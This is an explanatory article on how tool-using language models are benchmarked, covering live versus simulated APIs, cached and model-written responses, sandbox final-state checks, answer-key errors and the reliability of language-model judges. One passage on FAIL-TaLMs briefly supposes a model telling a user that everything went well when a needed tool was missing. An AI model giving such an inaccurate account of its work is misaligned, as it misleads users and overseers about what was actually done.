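In February 2025, the Berkeley leaderboard's list of tests, *Specifying Test Categories* on GitHub, included four "executable" categories and one for REST APIs, the most common kind of web API. The REST tests needed API keys and compared the model's output with what real services returned. An optional check looked for services that didn't respond as expected, but the evaluation continued even if it found any, so a service that was down could still have lowered a model's score.

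These categories no longer count towards the leaderboard. The release notes of 17 July 2025, copied by SourceForge (2025), include the line "Retire Executable Categories from Leaderboard". They don't mention the REST category, but it was almost certainly retired too, because it was the same kind of test. The instructions for the March 2026 release, on PyPI, no longer require its keys.

The release notes give no reason for the change, but the most likely one is the difficulty of depending on outside services. The same notes list fixes to the film database connection, the handling of API keys and an ambiguous executable question. These fixes don't prove why the developers dropped the tests, but AST matching needs far less of this kind of upkeep.

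Version 4 of the leaderboard brought back live calls in a web search category, which uses SerpAPI, a paid search service that requires a key. According to PyPI, users can switch to another search service by editing one function. However, two people who use different search engines are no longer running quite the same test. Someone without any key has to skip the category, which lowers the overall score.

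Old versions of the tests are also still available elsewhere. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version for the UK government's evaluation software that its maintainers updated in February 2026, supports only the simplest executable category, so its "BFCL score" comes entirely from a category that the leaderboard has retired.

The example in Inspect Evals also shows why some executable tests cause no trouble. A user has a die that rolls a six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model must call `calc_binomial_probability` with the right three numbers, and the program checks for an exact match. Running this calculation is as safe as matching its text, because it needs no key or outside service and the answer is always about 0.0013. An exchange-rate lookup needs a key and an outside service, and its answer changes over time.

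### The case for live testing

Mo and colleagues argue that the difficulties come largely from the choice of tools. MCP servers are distributed much like software packages, so researchers can download one and keep using the same version. Mo and colleagues packaged their 70 servers, which offer 527 tools, in a Docker environment that runs the same way on any computer. Researchers don't need to collect API keys to repeat the test.

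Three computer science students proposed 300 tasks from daily life and completed them with the tools. Three others removed duplicates and weak tasks, leaving 95. The tasks cover office work, lifestyle, leisure, finance, travel and shopping, and many depend on current information, such as news or share prices.

The model being tested has to search for its tools, and each search returns the five best matches. There is no stored answer to compare with because the right answer may change daily. Instead, a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, judges whether the attempt succeeded. It reads the task, a list of key points that a successful attempt must cover, the tool descriptions and the whole attempt.

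| Model (2025) | Tool calls per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.59 | 78.95% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.93 | 70.53% |
| GPT-5 | 7.24 | 52.63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.11 | 48.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.29 | 42.11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.31 | 30.53% |

These models are no longer current, but the results show that the method can separate strong models from weak ones. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 75 of the 95 tasks and Qwen3-32B completed 29, a gap that is hard to explain by bad luck with a few servers. Smaller gaps are less reliable. GPT-5 is only four tasks ahead of Qwen3-235B, and the judge agreed with human annotators on about four attempts in five. (Mo and colleagues give the figure as 81.05% in one place and 78.95% in another.)

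Docker preserves the tools but not the external data that some of them fetch, such as news and share prices. A change to a website's layout can also break a server that has worked for a year. Mo and colleagues' judge can handle a changed answer, but it can't compensate for a tool that returns nothing.

The choice of servers also limits what the benchmark can measure. Mo and colleagues give ticket search as an example travel task and product recommendations as an example shopping task, neither of which involves buying anything. Services that take payments or act on a user's account usually need a login, so a rule against API keys excludes most of the tools that could do harm. LiveMCPBench makes a good case for testing lookups and office work live, but it leaves bookings and refunds to simulations.

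### Missing tools as part of the test

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that benchmarks should test how a model behaves when a tool is missing, because users will encounter broken services too.

Their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, still needs tools that work, because otherwise nobody could tell a planned failure from an accidental one. Treviño and colleagues started with 1,106 free APIs that need no authorisation. GPT-4o turned each API's documentation into a Python function with several tests, and the researchers kept only the 906 tools that passed all their tests and responded within 20 seconds. These tools took 1.47 seconds to respond on average. Anyone can rerun the tests later to see which services are still up, which would have helped ToolBench's users.

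The 1,749 requests consist of 575 ordinary ones, 575 versions with a necessary tool removed and 599 with a necessary detail left out of the question. Treviño and colleagues split the missing-tool requests into 261 where a person could easily do the tool's job, such as adding 1 and 1, and 314 where they couldn't, such as simulating a rocket launch.

The two main scores, both shown as percentages in the table, are pass rate and awareness. Pass rate is the share of requests that the final answer solves, according to a majority of five GPT-4o judgements. Awareness is how often the model answers "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it has the right tools.

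| Model | Pass rate, all tools present | Pass rate, tool missing | Awareness, tool missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67 | 25 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 28 | 6 |
| Qwen-72B | 54 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama 405B | 53 | 24 | 2 |
| Llama 70B | 31 | 7 | 36 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same pass rates, so they would look equal on a benchmark that reported only that score. But Claude usually recognised that a tool was missing, and GPT-4o almost never did. The difference was even larger for tools that a person couldn't replace, at 85% for Claude and 9% for GPT-4o. These are also the fairest cases to compare, because a model that can add 1 and 1 without a calculator isn't really wrong to say that it has what it needs.

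ToolBench's pass rate merges these two abilities. In FAIL-TaLMs, run D's apology would fail on the pass rate because Roma has no booking, but the model could still earn credit for awareness. The separate scores would show that the user got no table and that the model detected a problem.

FAIL-TaLMs doesn't match run D exactly. It removes the missing tool from the list that the model receives, while in run D the model could see `book_table` and learned that the service was down only by calling it. Treviño and colleagues also measure awareness by asking the model a direct question. A model might answer correctly and still tell the user that everything went well, or it might not notice the gap until an error message arrives and then report it honestly.

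They also let the models ask a person for help. This raised the pass rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 25 and 30 points when the request lacked a detail, but changed neither when a tool was missing. Claude recognised the problem in about 70% of the missing-tool cases but asked for help in only 23%.

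## What can stand in for a real API?

Researchers who can't test on a live service have three main substitutes. They can replay the service's earlier responses, have a language model write the responses, or build a small working copy of the service locally. Replayed and model-written responses can cover thousands of APIs, but they suit lookups better than actions, because nothing keeps track of what the tested model has changed. A local copy records those changes, so the benchmark can compare the data at the end of an attempt with the data that a correct run would leave, and accept any sequence of actions that produces the same result. This works only if the benchmark's stored outcome is right, and audits have found many that are wrong.

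### Recorded responses

A cache stores each response under a key and returns it for any later call with the same key. In StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues built the key from the API's category, tool and name, plus the arguments of the call. When a model first requests the forecast for Paris, the program saves the response. Any model that later makes the same call gets the same forecast, even if the weather service has since shut down.

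They filled the cache with calls that Qin and colleagues had released with ToolBench, then added calls from their own experiments. After they removed most of the failed calls, 164,980 responses remained.

A cache can answer only calls that have been made before, and its hit rate is the share of calls it can answer. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues measured hit rates for eight combinations of model and search method, using three versions of the cache. The table shows four of the combinations.

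| Model and search method | Starting cache | Intermediate cache | Final cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), DFSDT | 11.7% | 35.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 11.6% | 35.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, DFSDT | 11.8% | 34.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version), DFSDT | 11.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% |

All eight hit rates with the final cache lie between 75.8% and 97.0%, but the intermediate cache, which already contained 91.6% of the final responses, had a hit rate of only about 35%. The last 13,800 or so responses therefore raised every hit rate by more than 40 points. Those responses probably came from the same models attempting the same tasks shortly before, since a model tends to repeat its own calls. The cache might contain far fewer of a new model's calls, and Guo and colleagues say they can't be sure it will work as well for later methods.

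A call can also miss the cache for trivial reasons. "Paris" and "Paris, France" are different arguments, so they produce different keys.

A more basic limitation is that the cache key leaves out everything that happened earlier in the attempt. Suppose a model lists Roma's bookings, adds one, and lists them again to check. The two list calls are identical, so the cache returns the same list twice. The new booking is missing from the second list, and a careful model might book the table again.

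### A language model in place of the service

StableToolBench handles each call in a fixed order:

1. Look for the call in the cache and return the stored response if there is one.
2. Otherwise, call the real API and return its response if the call succeeds.
3. If the real API fails, have GPT-4 Turbo write a response.

The program saves each new response in the cache, whether it came from the service or from GPT-4 Turbo. A response invented by GPT-4 Turbo therefore stays the same for every later model that makes the same call.

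GPT-4 Turbo writes a simulated response using the API's documentation, the arguments of the call and up to five recorded examples of real calls to the API. The prompt specifies an informative response of 100 to 200 words.

Guo and colleagues tested how realistic these responses were on a sample of 70 working APIs. They showed three people a real and a simulated response to the same call and asked which looked more like a real API's response. The annotators couldn't reliably tell them apart. They judged many pairs to be ties and picked the simulated response more often than the real one. One person then compared 50 simulated responses with the documentation and judged 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% uncertain.

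With only 50 responses, the true share of reasonable ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The chance of getting at least one unreasonable response also grows with the number of calls in a task. If an attempt relies on five simulated responses and each has an independent 90% chance of being reasonable, all five will be reasonable only 59% of the time.

Simulation made the scores stable. With up to half of the working tools switched off, the solvable pass rate of each of the eight combinations of model and search method varied by at most 3.7 points. Changing the version or randomness setting of the simulator, GPT-4 Turbo, moved the scores by at most 4.1 points. The models might still have scored differently if every response had come from a real API.

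A simulated API returns plausible responses that may not be true. Guo and colleagues write that if a user asks about today's weather, the simulator needs to give only a reasonable temperature, not the "real" one. This is enough to test whether a model picks the right tool and reports the result accurately. But a made-up temperature of 18 degrees in Paris can't show whether the user would have received correct information, and nobody can check an answer based on it against an outside source.

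Made-up responses may also contradict each other. A simulated search might return hotel 14 in Houston, and a simulated call for that hotel's details might describe a place in Dallas. The prompt for the details call contains no record of the search, so the two would agree only by luck or because of the recorded examples. This problem most affects tasks that pass a value from one tool to the next.

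The simulator also hides errors that a real service would return. Its prompt includes an error field but instructs GPT-4 Turbo to leave it empty. A real service would reject a customer number that doesn't exist, but GPT-4 Turbo may well return a convincing customer record. Run D couldn't happen here either, because if the booking service were down, GPT-4 Turbo would answer in its place and confirm a table for two at 7 pm.

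### MirrorAPI, a simulator trained on real responses

Relying on GPT-4 Turbo costs money, and OpenAI could change the model at any time. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an open model trained to simulate APIs would be the real solution, and in 2025 several of them built one. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* describes MirrorAPI, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses for 7,437 APIs on RapidAPI. The researchers collected real calls and had GPT-4o generate more pairs from them. They kept about 10,000 failed calls with missing or incorrect arguments so that MirrorAPI would learn to return errors for such calls.

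They compared simulated responses with real ones using BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Calls tested | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid calls to APIs with many training examples | 10.0 | 12.1 | 74.2 |
| Valid calls to APIs not used in training | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| Invalid calls to APIs not used in training | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 |

BLEU suits judging simulated API responses better than judging replies to users, because API responses have a fixed format. However, it gives a wrong temperature no more weight than a wrong field name. MirrorAPI imitates the APIs in its training data far better than the other models do. On new APIs, its lead is even larger for invalid calls but much smaller for valid ones. On those valid calls, a GPT-4o judge scored o1-preview higher than MirrorAPI for following the documentation and the request (7.67 against 6.86 out of 10).

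A substitute should also give the tested models the same scores they would get with the real services. The researchers wrote new requests and kept 158 whose APIs were all working. They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA on these requests with the real services, with GPT-4o as the simulator, and with MirrorAPI. The scores with MirrorAPI were close to the real ones, while those with GPT-4o as the simulator were much lower. This weakens the earlier result with human annotators, although the two findings don't strictly conflict because the annotators judged GPT-4 Turbo's responses, not GPT-4o's. A response that looks real to a person may still be a poor substitute for the real one.

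MirrorAPI can't test how a model handles an outage, because it doesn't simulate lost connections and the 158 requests exclude any service that was down. A benchmark could add failures deliberately, though.

Changing the simulator can change the scores a lot. With a version of MirrorAPI trained further on StableToolBench's cache, ToolLLaMA with DFSDT had a solvable pass rate of 22.9, about half the 46.6 it had scored in May 2024. ToolLLaMA was no worse, but the simulator was different and GPT-4o had replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. DFSDT also lost its clear lead over chain of thought. The researchers suggest that fewer APIs were failing, so going back to try another path helped less.

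### Sandboxes and final states

A sandbox is a local program with its own database and a set of tools that read or change it. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the data, so a model can book, refund or delete without harming anyone. API-Bank's local databases are a small example. Sandboxes are hard to scale because someone has to build and check every tool. The airline part of τ-bench, a widely used sandbox benchmark from 2024, has about a dozen tools, compared with ToolBench's 16,464 APIs.

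In τ-bench, the tested model works as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For example, the customer might want to cancel a flight, and the agent has to follow a written policy that allows only some cancellations.

According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an attempt passes only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain any information the task requires, such as a price. The benchmark obtains the correct outcome by running the reference calls on its own copy of the data. A program searches the messages for the exact text of the required information.

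Lookups don't change the database, so the agent can make any number of them in any order, and only the changes have to be correct. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of both kinds of step with three models. Each extra or missing change, compared with a successful run, cut the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. They sensibly conclude that safeguards should concentrate on the steps that change something. But part of the contrast comes from the scoring rule, since the database comparison would ignore a wasted lookup even if it had annoyed the customer.

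Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the benchmark and listed five kinds of check, from which each task can use a selection:

- **Database check:** the final data match the target.
- **Communication check:** the agent's messages contain the required text.
- **Action matching:** the reference calls appear somewhere in the attempt.
- **Status assertion:** a stated condition holds at the end, such as "the phone has service".
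- **Natural-language assertion:** a description of the conversation holds, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".

Here are the Roma runs under three of these checks, supposing that the task also requires the agent to tell the user "7 pm".

| Run | Database check | Communication check | Action matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail |
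| D | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The database check passes runs A and C and fails runs B and D, which agrees in all four cases with whether the user got a table for two at 7 pm. It passes run C even though that run took a route that isn't in the reference. The communication check rejects run A because its reply contains "seven" instead of "7 pm", which is the same problem that text comparison had, on a smaller scale. It would also accept "not booked for 7 pm". Action matching fails run C and passes run D, as the call-matching rules did.

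*A Matter of TASTE* notes that the main score in most τ-bench tasks leaves out the extra checks, and that papers usually report the final-state result. The reported score is therefore close to the result of the database check alone.

Sometimes the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, for example when the airline's policy forbids what the customer wants. An agent that refuses the request will then pass the database check, but so will one that crashes before producing any output.

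### How much of the final state to compare

Comparing the whole database catches side effects that nobody thought to look for. If the model books a table for 8 pm by mistake, then books one for 7 pm without cancelling the first, the extra booking makes the database differ from the target. But an exact comparison also rejects harmless differences. A correct booking would fail if the model added the note "window seat, if possible".

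By contrast, a status assertion such as "Roma has a booking for two at 7 pm" passes despite the note, but it also passes despite the forgotten table at 8 pm.

Barres and colleagues use only assertions in their telecom tasks, where the customer has a simulated phone and the agent has to explain how to fix it. This lets them generate tasks automatically. Each small problem comes with a function that creates it (turn on airplane mode), one that solves it (turn off airplane mode) and one that tests the result (check for service). A program combines these into 2,285 tasks and verifies that each task passes its tests only after all the solution steps. This should avoid many of the mistakes people make when they write reference solutions by hand.

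AppWorld combines the two approaches. It has 750 tasks in nine simulated apps with 457 APIs, and the model writes programs that operate the apps. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld scores a program by testing the final state, both for completion of the task and for unintended changes. For Roma, one test could check that the 7 pm booking exists and another that no other booking has changed. Any program that satisfies both would pass, whichever APIs it called. The designers still have to decide which changes count as unintended.

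ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools. According to *When Interfaces Speak*, it scores both intermediate and final milestones and checks for forbidden events. If a model cancels another customer's table to make room and then restores it, the final data could look correct, but a rule against touching other people's bookings would catch the mistake. Milestones can also give credit for partial progress, but a poorly chosen one brings back the bias towards a single route. If looking up free slots were a milestone in the Roma example, run A would lose credit for skipping a step it didn't need.

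The Berkeley leaderboard runs its multi-turn conversations in simulated services, such as a file system, and checks each turn in two ways. Patil and colleagues compare the state of the services with the state that the reference calls would leave. They also require the results of the reference calls to appear among the results of the model's calls, so that they can check turns that only look something up. Extra lookups don't count against the model. Run C would pass the state check but could fail the results check, because `reserve_slot` probably returns a different confirmation from `book_table`. Cuadron and colleagues object that the conversations follow content fixed in advance, so they don't capture a user whose goals are vague or change.

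A simulated customer can respond to the agent, but it adds errors of its own. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customers in τ-bench's retail tasks had an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12%. In their telecom tasks, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. When two agents' scores differ by only a few points, some of the difference may come from the simulated customers they happened to get.

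### What is live in Live API-Bench

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 2,500 "live" APIs that run on the tester's own computer and read from local copies of 11 databases. "Live" here means that the tools actually run and return real data during the test, which many benchmarks can't offer.

The databases come from BIRD, a collection of questions that people wrote about real-world data, each paired with an SQL database query that answers it. Elder and colleagues converted the queries into sequences of tool calls and kept only the sequences that returned the same result as the original query. Because the queries only read data, the benchmark compares the data returned by the model's calls with the correct result, rather than comparing the final state of the database. Unlike a weather forecast, the correct result never goes out of date, because the databases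 don't change.

The benchmark has three versions. In SLOT, the model gets seven general tools for tasks such as filtering and sorting data. SEL splits these into many narrower tools, and REST provides a separate endpoint for nearly every question. The table shows the best completion rate in each version, both when the model wrote all its calls at once and when it could see each result before making the next call.

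| Version | Tools offered per question | Calls needed, on average | Best rate, all calls at once | Best rate, one call at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7 | 2.7 | 7% | 15% |
| SEL | 49 | 2.9 | 16% | 17% |
| REST | 125 | 1 | 47% | 50% |

The models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer current, but their failures are still informative. They did worst with the smallest set of tools, because they had to chain several calls and refer correctly to earlier results. Many of the SLOT failures came from output in the wrong format, so the best model's 7% score doesn't mean it understood only 7% of the questions.

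A run that reaches the right data by a different route still gets full credit for completion. For example, if a question needs two filters, the model can apply them in either order. Elder and colleagues also score the names of the tools called by their position in the sequence, and a different route can lose points on that score. However, a wrong sequence passes on completion if it happens to return the right data, which can easily occur when the answer is zero or an empty list.

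### Errors in the answer keys

A final-state check accepts any sequence of actions that ends in an outcome listed in its answer key. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task in τ-bench and found that mistakes capped the achievable score at about 70% in the airline part and 92% in the retail part.

Some reference solutions broke the benchmark's own policy, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks. In one retail task, the reference solution was to exchange an item for the identical item, although the shop allows exchanges only for a different version. In one airline task, it was to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, but the policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do.

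Other answer keys were too narrow. One accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free bags, though the policy allowed either. The corrected version lists both. The key has to list every acceptable outcome, which is similar to the weakness of AST matching, where it has to list every acceptable call. Some instructions were too vague to lead to one outcome. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the key accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues counted 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions as lacking detail.

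They corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models from 2025 on both versions, averaging three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. One possible reason is that it had followed the policy on tasks where the answer key contradicted it, though the clearer instructions may also have helped. There are only 50 tasks, and GPT-5's new lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is three or four of them, so the exact order is uncertain. Its gain of more than 33 points is much harder to attribute to chance. In retail, where mistakes in the tasks had limited scores much less, the results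 also changed less.

A Princeton University leaderboard now separates the faulty τ-bench airline tasks from the rest. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as incorrect answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. The best score is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known problems. If a paper reports only "τ-bench airline", readers can't tell which set it used, and the choice of set can affect the score more than the choice of model.

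Live API-Bench inherits its answers from BIRD, which has errors too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports an audit of part of BIRD by SQL experts. It also corrects the errors found in 100 questions sampled from BIRD's development set, the set that Elder and colleagues used. Elder and colleagues verified that their tool calls return the same data as BIRD's queries, so if a query answers its question incorrectly, the tool calls will reproduce the mistake and still pass.

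### Scores in 2026

Sierra, which develops τ-bench, has adopted many of the corrections. It released a new version on 18 March 2026, according to Barres's web page. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits Amazon's audit and contributions from others, including Anthropic, for fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores from before the release therefore aren't directly comparable with later ones.

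The new version adds customer service for a bank, with 698 internal documents that the agent has to search. To handle a disputed payment, it may need to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order. Some tools appear only in the documents. An attempt passes if it makes the right changes to the bank's database, regardless of the quality of the conversation.

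GPT-5.2, the best model in the March tests, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. A final-state check can't show why the other 75% failed, so Sierra reran the tasks and gave the model the exact documents it needed. The score rose to 40%, so failing to find the documents accounted for about 15 of the 75 lost points. The model failed the remaining 60% of tasks even with the right documents.

Agents did much better on the older kinds of task. In Sierra's comparison of text and voice agents, text models that reason before replying completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed between 26% and 38% under realistic conditions, with background noise and interruptions. Often the voice agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't confirm the customer's identity, so it never got as far as changing the database.

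## How far can a language model be trusted to judge success?

In recent tests, language models that judge whole attempts agree with people on pass or fail in roughly 80% to 90% of cases. That is usually enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two models a few points apart. Each judge also tends to err in one direction, either rejecting too much good work or accepting too much bad work. Many make mistakes when the material they read lacks the evidence needed for a correct judgment.

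### Why some tasks need a judge

A final-state check works only if the task should change some data, and a matching score works only if there is a reference call or answer. Neither suits the ToolBench request for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston, because it changes no data and many different replies would satisfy the user. Somebody has to read the attempt and decide whether it succeeded, and a language model can do this thousands of times for much less than human graders would cost.

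The errors a judge can catch depend on its input. A judge given only the final answer can't tell a real booking from an invented one. With the whole trajectory, it can compare the answer with the tool results, though very long results may be truncated. Some benchmarks also give the judge a reference, such as the correct calls, a correct answer or a list of points that a good attempt must cover.

### Two reports on ToolBench's judge

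Qin and colleagues compared ToolEval, ToolBench's ChatGPT-based evaluator, with human annotators on 300 test requests per system. The annotators marked attempts by three systems as passed or failed, up to 900 in all, and ToolEval gave the same verdict 87.1% of the time. The annotators also chose between ChatGPT's attempts with ReACT and with DFSDT, and ToolEval agreed with their choice 80.3% of the time.

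Guo and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2024. They had three annotators label a smaller sample, then scored GPT-3.5 Turbo (the kind of model ToolEval used) and GPT-4 Turbo against those labels. Both models are now outdated.

| What the judge decides | Cases | GPT-3.5 Turbo correct | GPT-4 Turbo correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the request be solved? | 100 | 65% | 80% |
| Does the answer solve it? | 50 | 68% | 74% |
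| Which of two attempts is better? | 50 | 56% | 78% |

The small samples explain only part of the difference. With 50 cases, a score of 68% is compatible with a true rate of about 54% to 79%, and a score of 56% with a true rate of about 42% to 69%. Neither range reaches the 2023 figures.

Another difference is that Qin and colleagues compared final verdicts, while Guo and colleagues tested the decisions that lead to them. ToolEval's rules let a judge reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, if the judge wrongly labels the request in run D unsolvable, the apology passes as a refusal of an impossible request. A person who considers the request solvable would also pass the apology, because the model tried the only API available. The 2023 comparison would count the matching verdicts as agreement, while the 2024 solvability test would count the judge's label as an error.

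The attempts were probably harder to judge in 2024 as well. More than half of ToolBench's APIs no longer responded successfully, so there would have been more partial answers and apologies. Both reports can therefore be accurate, but the 87.1% doesn't show that ToolEval could identify why an attempt had passed.

Human judgment isn't a firm standard for the win rate either. Qin and colleagues describe "relatively low agreement" among human experts, who disagreed over whether a quick or a thorough path was better. No judge can agree with both sides, so the judge's 80.3% agreement with human annotators depends partly on which kind of path those annotators preferred.

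GPT-4 Turbo's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge is also uneven. On comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo got 39 of 50 right and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 28. On answers, they got 37 and 34 right, which is too close to show that GPT-4 Turbo was better. StableToolBench uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge its solvable pass rate, and in the May 2024 results GPT-3.5 Turbo led GPT-4 Turbo by 2.4 points. A judge that misjudges about a quarter of answers can't show which model is better when the gap is that small, unless its errors affect both models equally.

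### What an agreement rate hides

A judge can often agree with a human expert and still be poor at detecting failures. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, one judge checks whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. A human expert passed 90 of 100 conversations, so a judge that passed all of them would have agreed with the expert 90 times. The actual judge agreed 77 times, catching only 4 of the 10 bad conversations and wrongly flagging 17 good ones.

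Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge of simulated users has a kappa of 0.14, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The benchmark's main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, does much better at deciding whether the tested model completed its task. Three experts labelled 100 attempts and passed 44 by majority vote, while the judge passed 34. Random grading at those rates would produce agreement on about 52% of attempts. The judge and the experts agreed on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.71. Any two of the experts agreed on about 89%.

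Even kappa doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. The researchers tested four judges on the same 100 attempts:

| Judge (2026) | Agreement with experts | Good attempts rejected, of 44 | Bad attempts accepted, of 56 | Attempts passed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 3 | 10 | 51 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 12 | 2 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 7 | 9 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 18 | 2 | 28 |

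Qwen and Claude agree with the experts almost equally often, but Qwen is too generous and Claude is too strict. On the full benchmark, the smaller model Qwen 3.5-27B had a success rate of 34.9% when Claude judged its attempts and 47.3% when Qwen judged the same attempts. The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations between judges of 0.95 to 0.99. A reader can therefore compare models within one set of results fairly safely, but two papers that used different judges could report success rates more than ten points apart for identical behaviour.

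Language models judge better when the questions are narrow. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) splits each task into separate items. Its judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. It disagreed with the human about as often as it disagreed with its own answers on a second run, so there is little room for improvement on that kind of item.

Some reported agreement was measured in ways that made it easier to achieve. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives its judge grading notes that list a task's subgoals, and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. But it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which can only raise the figure. *ParaAgent* (2026) reports 89% agreement on the quality of an answer, 83% on its faithfulness and 81% on its usefulness. The 100 attempts in that check were reference solutions, presumably mostly good, so the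 check is a weak test of how well the judge catches bad ones.

### Harder tasks, with and without a reference

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, varied the difficulty of the task and whether the judge had a reference. They generated 3,808 synthetic business tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a verified sequence of two to five correct calls. They worded each request in an easy, a medium and a hard version, with the hard version vaguer but needing the same calls. Five models wrote calls for these requests. Six judges, which were either other models or copies of the same ones, evaluated the calls. The judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4. Each of the 321,648 evaluations consists of two verdicts, one with the correct calls in the judge's prompt and one without.

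The judge scores the choice of tools, the structure of the arguments, the order of the calls, and how much of the request the calls cover, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A program scores the same four items by comparing the calls with the correct ones. "Alignment" measures how close the two sets of scores are. If the program scores the order of the calls 0.33 and the judge scores it 1, alignment on that item is 33%.

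Without a reference, the best judge's alignment fell from about 92% on easy requests to about 80% on hard ones. Alignment fell roughly 1.5 times as fast without a reference as with one. On hard requests without a reference, the choice of judge made almost no difference. Verma and colleagues describe a ceiling of 77% to 82% that larger models don't exceed.

That ceiling is lower than it sounds. A judge that gave full marks to everything would differ from the program's score by exactly the tested model's error, so its alignment would equal that model's accuracy. The table compares this hypothetical judge with the average of the six real ones on hard requests.

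| Model that wrote the calls | Full marks for everything | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5 | 70.6 | 76.2 |

Differences of about a point mean little, since the paper's averages can shift by up to 1.5 points depending on the weighting. On the calls written by Llama-3.3-70B, six real judges did no better than a judge that never found a fault. They did better than that judge on the calls written by GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B, which had more faults. The judges were lenient partly because the prompt without a reference made full marks the default. Lowering the default to 0.5 raised alignment by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by no more than a point for the other three.

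Other changes helped less. Letting the judge QwQ-32B reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. Combining all six judges gave 79.5% on hard requests without a reference, against 79.8% for the best single judge. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but these judges mostly made the same ones.

A reference didn't help every judge. On average, it lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test on hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 84.6% without a reference and 78.9% with the correct one. It was also 78.9% when the reference held the correct calls for a different task, so the drop seems to have come from having any reference, whatever it contained.

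Gemini missed some errors when the reference was in its prompt. In one task, a user who had left cheese at 20°C asked for the bacterial growth rate, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life. The tested model never calculated the shelf life. With the reference, Gemini gave the sequence full marks and didn't mention the missing step. Without it, Gemini gave half marks because of a repeated call, but still overlooked the omission. In another task, a budget forecast used a predicted trend that no earlier call had produced, and Gemini noticed this only without the reference.

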